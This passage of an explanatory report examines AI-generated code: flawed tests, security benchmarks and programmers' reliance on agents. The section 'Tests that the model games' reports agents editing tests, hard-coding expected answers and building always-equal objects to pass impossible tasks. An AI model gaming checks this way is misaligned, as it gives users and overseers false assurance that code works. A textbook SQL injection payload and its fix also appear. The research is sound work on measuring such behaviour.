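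A second programmer might misread the task too, but probably not in the same way. A fresh session with the same model is a weaker safeguard, because GPT-5 made much the same mistake in all five attempts at many of Mehta's problems. EvalPlus avoided this by using ChatGPT only for the test inputs and taking the expected answers from checked solutions. Most users can't do that, because they wouldn't need to generate a program if they already had a correct one.

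### Tests that the model games

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the task description. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognises primes, while a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. They told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking the instructions.

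GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench problems in which one expected value in the tests was wrong, but only 2.9% of short puzzles altered in the same way. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that checked for the test's input and returned the expected answer, or created objects that count as equal to anything.

How often models cheated depended heavily on their instructions and on whether they could hand the problem to a person. On puzzles with contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench version, strict instructions alone lowered it only from 66% to 54%, but the option to hand the problem to a person cut it to 9%. That option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, though agents then solved fewer of the ordinary problems.

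GPT-5 cheated on three-quarters of the tasks that an honest agent could not pass, so that rate does not apply to its normal work. But an agent is under similar pressure whenever it can't find a real fix, and the SWE-bench audit suggests that tests that reject correct code are not rare.

Results for newer models vary widely. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had a cheating rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, or 20.0% with a prompt that discourages cheating. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of runs when it worked alone. In a follow-up, Luna cheated in 30 of 68 runs when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted,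 and in 4 of 68 without that sentence. Many companies have this rule for merging code.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on larger tasks that were possible to do honestly, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own. Hidden tests then combined the same features, as real use would. For a database, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might do both in one query. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps. Among the runs with the largest gaps, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size.

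Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, meaning that the agent exploited the tests instead of doing the job, but that seems too broad. One agent clearly did this when it wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs. But an agent that tries to build a database and fails to make its parts work together has written a bug, as human programmers also do. Either way, the user gets a program that passes the visible tests but doesn't work.

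### The same is true of human code

People also rely on imperfect tests when releasing code. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 human-written reference solutions. One, which checks whether a date is valid, rejects 31 December because of a missing pair of brackets, and none of the original tests exposed the error.

This allows a rough comparison between people and a model. Of GPT-4's 145 programs that passed the original tests, 20 (14%) failed the stronger ones. Of the human solutions, 11% had defects, and three of the 18 defects were slow code rather than wrong answers. The people had also written the problems, which should have helped them. So for small functions, passing HumanEval's tests was nearly as good a sign of correct code from GPT-4 as from people.

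Agents also make it easier to test more, because they can write in minutes tests that a programmer with a deadline would skip. In 2023, EvalPlus expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold with ChatGPT's help. OpenAI now uses agents to inspect the tests, which it says exposes flaws that were once impractical to look for.

There is less evidence that this makes agents' work better tested in practice. The FeatureArc agents rarely went back to test earlier stages, even though rerunning old tests takes very little effort. In SpecBench, giving agents more rounds of testing and revision did not reliably narrow the gap between results on visible and hidden tests, and in some settings it widened it.

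## How often generated code is insecure

Because ordinary tests seldom cover misuse, a program can pass all of them and still be insecure. Take a function that removes an address from a mailing list:

```
def unsubscribe(cursor, email):
    cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscriptions WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
    return cursor.rowcount
```

SQL is the language in which programs give commands to a database, and this function builds its SQL command by joining pieces of text. If a visitor enters ana@example.com, the database receives

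```
DELETE FROM subscriptions WHERE email = 'ana@example.com'
```

and deletes Ana's subscriptions, as it should. But a visitor can also enter `x' OR '1'='1`, and then the database receives

```
DELETE FROM subscriptions WHERE email = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark after the x ends the address early, so the database reads the rest of the visitor's text as part of the command. Since '1' equals '1' in every row, it deletes everybody's subscriptions. The usual remedy is to pass the address separately from the command:

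```
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscriptions WHERE email = %s", (email,))
```

Whatever the visitor enters now counts only as an address. Both versions pass tests on ordinary addresses. (A tester who happened to try o'neil@example.com would get an error from the unsafe version, and might then find the flaw.)

Joining the text in this way allows SQL injection, as on the login page in the first section, and is a weakness wherever it appears. It is also an exploitable vulnerability if the function runs behind a public web page, where anybody can exploit it, but not if the list's owner runs it by hand on a private computer, because nobody else can supply the harmful text. Even on a public page, an attack happens only if somebody finds the page and tries. Many studies of generated code count weaknesses and some run exploits, but neither method measures how many attacks follow.

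### The 40% figure

The best-known figure is that about 40% of Copilot's code was vulnerable. It comes from *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), which tested Copilot in the summer of its release on 89 scenarios. Of these, 54 were based on the list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses published every year by MITRE, which maintains the CWE catalogue. The researchers left out seven weaknesses that their method could not check well and wrote three scenarios for each of the other 18. Each was a short, incomplete program that stopped where the obvious way to continue could introduce the weakness. The remaining scenarios were 17 versions of a single database task and 18 tasks in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips.

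They asked Copilot for 25 completions of each scenario, then discarded duplicates and code that would not compile even after small repairs. This left 1,689 programs. Where they could, they checked these with CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, which inspects code for suspicious patterns without running it. They checked the rest by hand.

| Part of the study | Scenarios | Programs | Vulnerable |
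|---|---|---|---|
| 18 common weaknesses, in C and Python | 54 | 1,084 | 44.0% |
| Versions of one database task, in Python | 17 | 407 | 37.3% |
| Six hardware weaknesses, in Verilog | 18 | 198 | 28.3% |

The rate depended heavily on the type of weakness. When a program had to keep users from reaching files outside a permitted folder, 60% of the completions failed, compared with 19% when it had to put a visitor's text safely into a web page. Across all 89 scenarios, Copilot's top suggestion was vulnerable 39% of the time, so a user who took the first suggestion would have been about as likely to get vulnerable code as one who chose at random.

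Pearce and colleagues' figure of 40% is an underestimate in two respects. They checked each scenario only for the weakness it was written to test, so a login function could store passwords badly and still count as secure in a scenario about database commands. They also gave unfinished code the benefit of the doubt, so a program counted as secure if Copilot built an unsafe command but stopped before sending it to the database.

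But they did not test whether the programs worked or whether an attacker could exploit the weaknesses they found. A completion that updated a record when the prompt asked for a deletion could count as secure, and a vulnerable completion might have been too broken to use. So the figure is the share of programs with a particular weakness, and the share among programs that somebody would keep could be higher or lower.

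Some of the failures came from outdated practices. Websites should store passwords only in scrambled form, so that a thief who copies the database cannot read them. Copilot often scrambled them with MD5, a method that programmers once considered safe but that is now easy to break. Public code still contains plenty of MD5, so a model that predicts public code will keep suggesting it.

The surrounding code strongly affected the results of the database task, which was to write an unsubscribe function like the one above. In the original version of the task, 6 of 25 completions were vulnerable. When the file also contained a safely written database function, none of 18 completions were vulnerable, but when that function was unsafe, 17 of 18 were. Chen and colleagues had predicted that Codex would imitate existing code in this way. A project with unsafe database code will therefore tend to get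 more of it. Asking for the code "in a secure manner" did not help: 10 of 25 completions were vulnerable, though the increase from 6 could easily be chance.

GitHub objected that the 40% applies only to situations where flaws are likely. That is correct, and Pearce and colleagues themselves describe their scenarios as artificial and aimed at specific weaknesses. Suppose that 5% of the code people request from Copilot handles something sensitive, such as passwords or database commands, and that the rest cannot contain any of the listed weaknesses. If 40% of the sensitive code is vulnerable, then only 2% of all the code is. (The 5% is invented, and the study does not supply a real value.)

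Still, the objection weakens the headline figure more than it reduces the risk. The sensitive 5% is the part of a program that attackers look at, and one unsafe command can expose a whole database. A user who doesn't know which code is sensitive also has no reason to check that part more carefully than the rest.

### Whether Copilot improved

Two years later, Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, repeated the Python part of the main experiment with a newer Copilot. They used 29 scenarios covering 12 weaknesses, and report that the vulnerable share fell from 36.54% to 27.25%. (Their introduction gives 35.35% and 25.06% instead.)

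The starting figure seems to contain a copying error. For a scenario about connecting to a database, their table lists the original study's result as 1 vulnerable program out of 22, but Pearce and colleagues reported 11 out of 21. Correcting this raises the starting figure to 38.4%, which makes the improvement look larger.

A change of definition matters more, and it has the opposite effect. Pearce and colleagues counted weak scrambling of passwords as a vulnerability, while Majdinasab and colleagues chose not to consider how strong the scrambling was. In the first password scenario, Pearce and colleagues found 18 of 20 programs vulnerable, and Majdinasab and colleagues found none of 10. On the 25 scenarios that involve neither stored passwords nor file permissions, the share of vulnerable programs fell only from 35% to 32%, according to the two papers' tables. Much of the reported improvement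 may therefore come from the looser definition.

The newer Copilot did better in some scenarios and worse in others. Vulnerable programs fell from 8 out of 12 to none out of 16 for an unsubscribe page, but rose from 12 out of 25 to 19 out of 27 for a function that saves messages to a database. The newer version clearly wrote some database commands more safely, but it didn't do so reliably.

### Why working and secure code need measuring together

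A measure that covers only security would count an empty program as secure, because it contains no weaknesses. Kadam cites a re-evaluation of methods for generating secure code, which found that static analysis had overestimated their success by a factor of 7 to 21. Between 37% and 60% of the outputs counted as secure did not work.

Kadam also compared 29 such methods on one model, Gemma 4 31B. The baseline was to generate several answers and keep the one an automatic system ranked highest. Of the 29 methods, 23 beat this baseline at reducing warnings from a security scanner, but only 6 beat it at producing code that was both working and secure. Most of those differences were small enough to be due to chance. Even so, reducing scanner warnings was evidently much easier than producing working, secure code.

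BaxBench, a benchmark that Vero, Mündler and colleagues published in 2025, deals with this by testing whether code works before testing whether it is secure. It asks a model to write complete backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server and handle users' data. Its 392 tasks cover 28 applications, each to be built in 14 programming frameworks. The researchers ran ordinary tests on each program and then attacked it with exploits that experts had prepared. Kadam reports that the attacks succeeded against around half of each model's correct programs.

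This is stronger evidence than a CodeQL warning because the attack worked on a running program. It also addresses part of GitHub's objection, since a whole backend normally has to deal with untrusted visitors, which makes the tasks closer to real requests than a program cut off just before a dangerous line. But backends are among the more exposed kinds of software, and the rate is probably lower for something like a script that draws charts.

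### How SusVibes turns old mistakes into tasks

BaxBench starts from an empty folder, but agents often add features to existing projects. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this called SusVibes, with 186 feature requests drawn from 100 open-source Python projects. For each feature, a human programmer had once written a working but insecure version, and the project had later fixed the vulnerability.

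Zhao and colleagues began with about 20,000 records of security repairs. To build their tasks, they kept those in Python projects where the repair had also changed the project's tests, since the new tests presumably check for the flaw.

1. They went back to the version of the project just before the repair, which contained the insecure feature.
2. An agent deleted the code for that feature, and a second agent wrote a request to build it, without mentioning security.
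3. A third agent compared the request with the repaired code. If the repaired code did anything that the request didn't call for, the process went back a step and deleted a larger piece.
4. The researchers ran the project's tests on three versions. The one with the feature deleted had to fail. The insecure one had to pass the ordinary tests but fail the security tests, and the repaired one had to pass both.
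5. Five software engineers read the security tests, and rewrote those that might reject a secure solution merely because it differed from the project's own.

The resulting tasks are fairly large and cover 79 types of weakness. The repaired feature takes 175 lines on average, in a project of about 236,000 lines.

One task is to write the part of a web library that keeps track of who is logged in. When somebody logs in, the site gives the browser a token, which should stop working after a set time. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote code that read both the time limit and the token's age but never compared them. Logging in worked, but anyone who stole a token could keep using it indefinitely.

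Other flaws are milder. In Django, a popular web framework, an agent wrote a password check that answers immediately for certain accounts. By timing the replies, an attacker could learn which usernames exist. This would help in sending fake emails but would not give access to any account. Each of the two examples counts as one insecure solution.

### What the early agents achieved

Zhao and colleagues tested four models, each in three harnesses. A harness is the software that lets a model read files, run commands and see the results. In the table, the first number is the percentage of tasks with a working solution, and the second is the percentage with a working and secure solution.

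| Harness | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 57.0 / 11.8 | 37.1 / 12.9 | 21.5 / 5.4 | 18.3 / 6.5 |
| OpenHands | 53.2 / 11.8 | 50.5 / 10.8 | 36.0 / 9.1 | 19.9 / 8.1 |
| Claude Code | 41.4 / 5.9 | 34.9 / 6.5 | 40.3 / 8.6 | 12.9 / 3.8 |

Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent was the best agent at writing working code. It solved 57.0% of the tasks, but only 11.8% securely, so 79.3% of the solutions that passed the ordinary tests contained a known type of flaw.

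The SusVibes results do not show that agents write less secure code than people. The researchers chose each task because a person had got it wrong, so the original programmers would score 100% for working code and 0% for secure code. The test that Jesse and colleagues ran on Codex, using simple bugs, had the same limitation. An agent that avoids a fifth of the mistakes in SusVibes has done better than the original programmers did the first time. SusVibes does not test whether the agent also makes mistakes where those programmers made none.

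Kadam describes an experiment in which Asare and colleagues had Copilot complete C and C++ code at points where programmers had once introduced vulnerabilities. Copilot wrote the same vulnerable code more often than the fixed version, but not as consistently as the programmers had.

The models that wrote the most working code did not write the most secure code. To compare them fairly, Zhao and colleagues looked only at tasks that all four models had solved. On those tasks, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's and 18.3% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced working code least often of the four. No harness can have had more than 37 shared tasks, so I wouldn't read much into the exact ranking.

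### Whether a warning helps

All of these agents had received a general reminder to follow good security practice. Zhao and colleagues tried two stronger measures with Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent. In one, they told the agent which type of weakness the task involved. In the other, they gave it the benchmark's list of weakness types and had it choose the relevant ones before it started.

| Instructions | Working | Working and secure |
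|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Told the type of weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |
| Chose likely types itself | 50.0% | 14.5% |

Telling the agent which weakness to avoid produced six more secure solutions out of 186 tasks, but three fewer working ones. Changes that small could be chance. The loss of working solutions was clearer when the agent chose which weaknesses to guard against, with 13 fewer working solutions and five more secure ones. It picked about seven types of weakness per task, though nearly every task involved only one, and it still often missed the right one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent guarding against many dangers neglects other parts of its task.

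More surprisingly, telling the agent what kind of flaw to avoid helped little, and about 73% of its working solutions were still insecure. Evidently, an agent told that a task involves expired logins, for example, can still miss where in a large project the check has to go. A vibe coder who can't name the flaw is worse off, because they can't mention it in the prompt.

General requests for quality are unreliable too. When Kadam added instructions to write high-quality code to four newer models' prompts, the share of short programs that both worked and were secure fell by 1 to 9 percentage points for three of the models and rose by 11 for the fourth.

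### Current models

Kadam also tested thirteen models that were current in October 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. On SusVibes, each of the frontier models produced working but insecure code on 38% to 44% of the tasks.

The newer models have improved only slightly on Claude 4 Sonnet. Its 79.3% is a share of working solutions, whereas Kadam's four in ten is a share of all tasks. On Kadam's measure, Claude 4 Sonnet's figure is 57.0 − 11.8, or 45.2%.

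That comparison is misleading in the other direction, because a model that solves more tasks has more chances to solve them insecurely. Suppose a newer agent produces working but insecure solutions for 40% of all tasks. If it solves 85% of the tasks, 47% of its working solutions are insecure, a large improvement on 79.3%. If it solves only 60%, the share is 67%. The share can't be lower than 40%, which is what it would be if the agent solved every task.

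BaxBench gives firmer evidence of progress. The three closed models in Kadam's study wrote backends that were correct and survived the attacks on 56% to 59% of the tasks. The attacks therefore succeeded against at most 44% of their correct programs, or 30% or less if only 80% of the programs were correct. In 2025 the share was around half. The leading open models wrote correct backends that survived the attacks on 40% to 52% of tasks, and the smaller ones did so on 26% to 33%.

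Kadam concludes that security rises with capability. Across the thirteen models, scores on recent programming contests had a correlation of 0.97 with scores on BaxBench, where 1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly. Part of this correlation arises because BaxBench gives credit only to secure programs that also work. If half of every model's correct programs were insecure, a model with 80% correct would score 40% on BaxBench and a model with 40% correct would score 20%, although neither was more careful. Security warnings per thousand lines are better evidence, because a program can avoid them without working. These fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.97, but they come from automatic scanners and share the scanners' faults.

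Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools, reported in 2025 that it had given more than 100 models 80 short coding tasks and found security flaws in 45% of the results. Newer and larger models did no better than older and smaller ones. Veracode has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and it judged the code with its own scanner rather than by attacking running programs. The tasks covered only four types of flaw, so models could have become better at avoiding many others without affecting the result.

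The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The pass rate among completed programs can stay flat while more tasks are done both correctly and securely, for the reason just given. But the fall in warnings and the BaxBench results suggest that the programs the best models complete have also become somewhat more secure. On this point Kadam's evidence is better, because it is more recent and includes actual attacks.

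### Why results on the same tasks differ

The harness alone can change a model's score a lot, even if the model writes code just as carefully. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, switching from SWE-agent to Claude Code raised the share of tasks that Kimi K2 got working from 21.5% to 40.3%, but lowered Claude 4 Sonnet's from 57.0% to 41.4%.

Models may also have memorised the answers, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. The repairs behind SusVibes are public, and some are up to ten years old. Zhao and colleagues removed each project's version history so that an agent could not look up the repair, but the model may already have learned it in training. A model that reproduces a memorised repair will pass the security tests without identifying the vulnerability. Memorisation would not help it in the same way with a new feature in a private project.

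Organisers who try to correct for recalled repairs have to decide which tasks to leave out. Suppose an agent solves 60 of the 186 tasks securely, or 32%. If the organisers find that it recalled the repair in 20 of those 60 and exclude them, its score falls to 40 out of 166, or 24%. Kadam's figures are hard to compare with those of the Agent Security League, a security vendor's leaderboard, because a gap between them may reflect a different harness, a different set of tasks or a stricter treatment of recalled repairs.

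### Why the percentages cannot be averaged

| Source | Code | Counted as insecure if | Insecure | As a share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | Copilot, 2021 | it had one particular weakness | about 40% | programs that compiled |
| Majdinasab and colleagues | Copilot, 2023, Python only | it had one particular weakness | about 27% | programs that compiled |
| BaxBench | Several models, 2025 | an attack succeeded | around half | correct programs |
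| Zhao and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent | it failed a security test | 79.3% | working solutions |
| Kadam | Frontier models, 2026 | it failed a security test | 38% to 44% | all tasks |

Averaging these numbers would not produce a meaningful rate. One run of Claude 4 Sonnet gives 79.3% as a share of working solutions, but 45.2% as a share of all tasks. The studies also count different things. A program can have a weakness that no attack in BaxBench would reach, or it can survive those attacks and still have a flaw that nobody tested for.

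The choice of tasks is a bigger obstacle to estimating how much everyday generated code is insecure. Pearce and colleagues wrote scenarios that invited particular flaws, and Zhao and colleagues collected cases where people had already introduced them. An estimate would need a random sample of what people actually ask for, including requests where security hardly matters. Studies of flaws in generated code from real projects come closer to that. To learn whether generated code is less secure than what people would have written, researchers have to give people the same tasks.

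## How programmers decide to accept generated code

The failure rates given so far are for code as a model or agent leaves it, before a user reviews it. The user may catch a defect before accepting the code, or may accept it without looking at it.

Programmers accept generated code when they press a key to keep a suggestion, approve an agent's edit or merge its pull request. They often trust the code they accept, meaning they believe it is probably right. But they can also accept code they distrust to see what happens when it runs, or reject a suggestion they trust because they want something else.

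Relying on code means using it without checking it further. Whether that is justified depends on what a check would cost and what it would save. A check is worth making if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the code has a defect, *q* the chance that the check would find it, *L* the loss if nobody finds it, and *c* the cost of the check. A person over-relies when they skip a check that passes this test. (If no check is good enough and the expected loss outweighs the code's value, they shouldn't use the code at all.)

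Suppose a tool generates a loop that adds up a list of prices, and an expert accepts it without reading it. The numbers in this example are invented. The tool has written hundreds of such loops correctly, so the expert estimates a 1% chance of a defect. Reading the loop would reveal a defect 90% of the time, and a missed defect would show up in the next test run and take 20 minutes to fix. Reading would therefore save an average of 0.01 × 0.9 × 20 minutes, or about 11 seconds. If reading takes 15 seconds, the expert is right to skip it.

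Suppose a novice accepts, without reading it, code that encrypts a clinic's patient records. The chance of a weakness is 20%, and a leak would do harm equivalent to 1,000 hours of work. The novice can't recognise weak encryption, so *q* is zero and reading the code would waste time. A two-hour review by a specialist who finds the weakness four times in five would prevent harm equivalent to 160 hours of work on average. Using the code without that review is over-reliance, even if the novice reads every line.

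Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues, in *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?*, describe over-reliance as making optimistic assumptions about a model's output that lead to harm. By that definition, the novice did not over-rely on the model if the encryption turns out to be sound. It seems better to judge the decision by the information the person had when making it. Sound encryption would then not justify the novice's decision, and an expert could reasonably accept a loop that turns out to be the one in a hundred that is wrong.

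### What people did with completion tools

Early users of Copilot turned down most of its suggestions. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, matched survey answers from 2,047 users with four weeks of their usage records from GitHub. Users accepted about 27% of the completions they saw. Ten minutes later, the average user had left 46% of the accepted completions untouched and 76% at least mostly unchanged.

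Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub examined which of these measurements best predicted how productive users felt. The acceptance rate was the best predictor, but its correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation between users. The share of accepted completions that survived ten minutes unchanged had a correlation of zero. The researchers reasonably suggest that a rough draft can help as much as a finished line. Still, people evidently felt more productive when they accepted more code, whether or not they kept it unchanged.

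American users accepted a slightly larger share of suggestions at weekends (23.5%) than in working hours (21.2%). The difference came mainly from who was programming, and perhaps from what they were working on. People who normally programmed on weekdays accepted a smaller share than usual when they worked at a weekend, which is evidence against the idea that people check less when they are relaxed.

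Programmers didn't always approve of the suggestions they accepted. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, recorded 21 programmers at their own organisation as they worked with Copilot for about 12 minutes each. Immediately afterwards, the programmers watched the recordings and labelled what they had been doing. Checking suggestions took 22.4% of their time, more than any other activity, while writing new code took 14%.

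On 61 occasions the programmers put off thinking about a suggestion, usually by accepting it and planning to check it later. Some wanted to see the code in the editor's normal colours. Others were getting a program one line at a time and couldn't judge the first lines without the rest. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. Much of the postponed checking therefore did happen, and it led to changes. But they went back to check immediately only about half the time, even though the task was short and they were being observed. A postponed check is easier to forget in a project that lasts months.

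In *Expectation vs. Experience*, Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022) gave 24 people, nearly all students, one short Python task with Copilot and another with an ordinary completion tool that suggests a word at a time. Some participants put off checking Copilot's code when they didn't understand it, and twelve said the code was hard to understand and change. Five failed their task with Copilot and two failed with the ordinary tool. Nineteen preferred Copilot, although it made no significant difference to participants' speed or success.

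The researchers counted eight instances of over-reliance. One participant accepted some code with the remark "Not exactly sure what this does. I'll figure it out later". The task was to collect the links from a web page, and Copilot had suggested searching the page's text for a pattern, which is very hard to get right. A better method was available, but the participant spent the full 20 minutes trying to repair the pattern and failed. Because the code visibly didn't work, the participant lost time but wasn't deceived for long.

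### What people do with agents

Programmers using a completion tool decide whether to accept code every few lines, whereas an agent can do much more between decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code up to April 2026. On average, Claude responded to each instruction with about ten actions (such as reading a file, editing code or running a command) and 2,400 words of output. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

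The agent did more work per instruction for users with more expertise, which Claude rated from transcripts. An instruction typically led to five actions and 600 words of output when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and to 12 actions and 3,200 words when the user seemed to be an expert. Experts, who are best able to review the agent's work, therefore have more of it to review per instruction.

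Experienced users are less likely to approve each action individually. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Some of this difference may be selection, since people who dislike how the agent works are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

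The same experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users had changed how they supervised the agent, from approving every step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, describes experienced users as not intervening much more often.

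The reasons for interrupting favour the second reading. Users made only 32% of interruptions to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. They made others because it was slow or because they already had enough help. If that 32% share holds for experienced users, they stepped in with a correction or missing information in about 3% of turns. They may have read the finished code afterwards, which these figures don't measure.

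Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the actions for which Claude Code asked permission. This doesn't prove that they were careless, since a perfect reviewer would also have approved 97% if that share of the actions were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they were willing to refuse when they had something substantial to consider.

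In August 2026, for new sessions on most of its paid plans, Anthropic began replacing these requests for approval with an automatic check that blocks dangerous actions. The check isn't designed to find ordinary bugs, so users who want to find them have to choose to read the code, now that the tool no longer pauses for approval at each edit.

None of these measurements gives the share of generated code that people read. The only evidence on that is programmers' own accounts, mostly from before agents became common. For *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 software professionals, all of whom dealt with security at least sometimes. The interviewees generally mistrusted AI suggestions but used them widely for security-critical work, and said they checked them in much the same way as code from people. They averaged nearly 15 years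 in the industry, so they probably checked more carefully than most programmers.

*My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI* (Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya, 2025) surveyed a broader group of 105 professionals, students and hobbyists. 61% were more cautious about releasing generated code than their own, and 44% spent more time reviewing its security, while 20% did not. Junior developers tended to think the tools made them better at writing secure code, and senior developers tended to think the opposite. The juniors may be mistaken, since people who used an assistant in an experiment by Perry and colleagues wrote less secure code but believed it was more secure.

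### Distrust and continued use

More developers distrust the accuracy of AI tools than trust it, but most use the tools anyway. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed over 49,000 developers (*Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI*, 2025). Of those surveyed, 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, 33% trusted it, and 3% trusted it highly (ADTmag, 2026). A year earlier, 31% had distrusted it (The Letter Two, *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises*, 2025). Over the same year, the share who used the tools or planned to rose from 76% to 84%, and 47% used them daily (The Decoder, *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*).

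Only about 21% of respondents didn't use the tools, including those who planned to start soon. If the same people answered both questions, at least a quarter of developers used tools whose accuracy they distrusted.

Using a tool one distrusts can be sensible. A tool that is wrong a third of the time can still save time if its errors are easy to spot, and distrust may make people check more. But developers' most common complaint, from 66% of them, was about solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", and errors of that kind are harder to find. In addition, 45% said that debugging generated code takes longer. The survey also measured opinions about AI tools in general, and someone who doubts the tools in general may still accept a particular function without checking it carefully.

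### Why checking is hard to keep up

Chen and colleagues worried in 2021 that automation bias would get worse as models improved. The best evidence here on how checking lapses comes from an experiment with commands rather than code. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with an agent and replaced one of its routine permission requests with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

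Anthropic published this to promote its automatic check, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Some of the decline may also have occurred because people who click quickly get through more requests, so they made up a larger share of those who reached the fiftieth. Even so, 13.6% is very low for something that was meant to be obvious, and a subtle bug in a long edit is much harder to notice than a dangerous command.

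People have less reason to look closely after a long run of correct code, and two other things probably make the problem worse. Reviewers of human code can take clumsy names or odd formatting as a hint that the writer was inexperienced or rushed, and slow down, but generated code tends to look equally tidy whether it is right or wrong. And a reviewer who gets three times as many changes to check in the same amount of time has a third as long for each, so they would miss more even if they stayed just as attentive.

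### How better code can mean more defects

The number of changes, the defect rate and the quality of checking combine simply:

undetected defects = changes × defect rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a team makes 100 changes by hand, 10% of them have a defect, and the team catches 60% of the defects. Four defects get through. With an agent, the team makes 300 changes and only 8% are defective, but people check less carefully and catch 40% of the defects, so about 14 get through (300 × 0.08 × 0.6). These numbers are invented, as are the variations below.

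| Case | Changes | Defective | Caught | Defects that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 100 | 10% | 60% | 4.0 |
| With an agent | 300 | 8% | 40% | 14.4 |
| Agent, no extra changes | 100 | 8% | 40% | 4.8 |
| Agent, checking as good as before | 300 | 8% | 60% | 9.6 |
| Agent, much better checking | 300 | 8% | 85% | 3.6 |
| Agent, much better code | 300 | 2% | 40% | 3.6 |

Most of the increase comes from the extra changes. But the worse checking alone outweighs the improvement in the code, since even with 100 changes, 4.8 defects would get through instead of 4. With 300 changes, the team breaks even if it catches 83% of the defects, or if the defect rate falls to about 2.2% while the team still catches 40% of them. If the number of changes rises by only a quarter and checking doesn't get worse, 4 defects get through in both cases.

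Whether 14 bugs are worse than 4 depends on what the extra changes are for. The agent's rate is 4.8 bugs per hundred changes, so a customer who uses one feature is only slightly more likely to encounter a bug, and the team has delivered three times as much. The total matters more for security, because an attacker can often do serious damage with a single flaw and has 14 to look for.

The model also weights every defect equally, although a misaligned button matters far less than a leaked password. A team could catch only 40% of its defects and still do well if it caught the serious ones.

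### When it makes sense not to check

Programmers can argue that skipping review is reasonable when a defect would do little harm. If someone builds a chart for a single meeting and looks at the result, a defect might waste ten minutes. With an 8% chance of a defect and a 40% chance of spotting it by reading the code, review would save about 20 seconds on average, and almost any reading takes longer. Reviewing everything with equal care would also use up attention that the risky parts need. Anthropic similarly argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, without having to approve every action. People rejected 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests, which suggests that they do focus their attention selectively.

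This reply seems right about prototypes and personal tools, and it means that a low rate of review is not by itself evidence of over-reliance. It is weaker for software that other people use. Checking takes the developer's time and effort, but customers may suffer most of the harm if the code fails, so a developer may skip a check that would be worthwhile once everyone's losses were counted.

Selective review also requires people to know which changes are risky, and the novice with the encryption code may not. People can't count on noticing a risky change either, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous request that came among routine ones. It is probably safer to decide in advance that somebody competent will always carefully review certain parts, such as logins and payments.

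The stakes can also change after a programmer accepts the code. If a shop owner vibe codes a booking tool for private use and opens it to customers a year later, the possible loss is much greater, even though nobody has changed or read the code.

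## Whether people with an assistant produce worse code than people without one

Pearce and colleagues found weaknesses in about 40% of Copilot's raw suggestions. This doesn't show whether people who use Copilot write less secure code than people who don't, because programmers reject or repair some suggestions and also write insecure code without an assistant.

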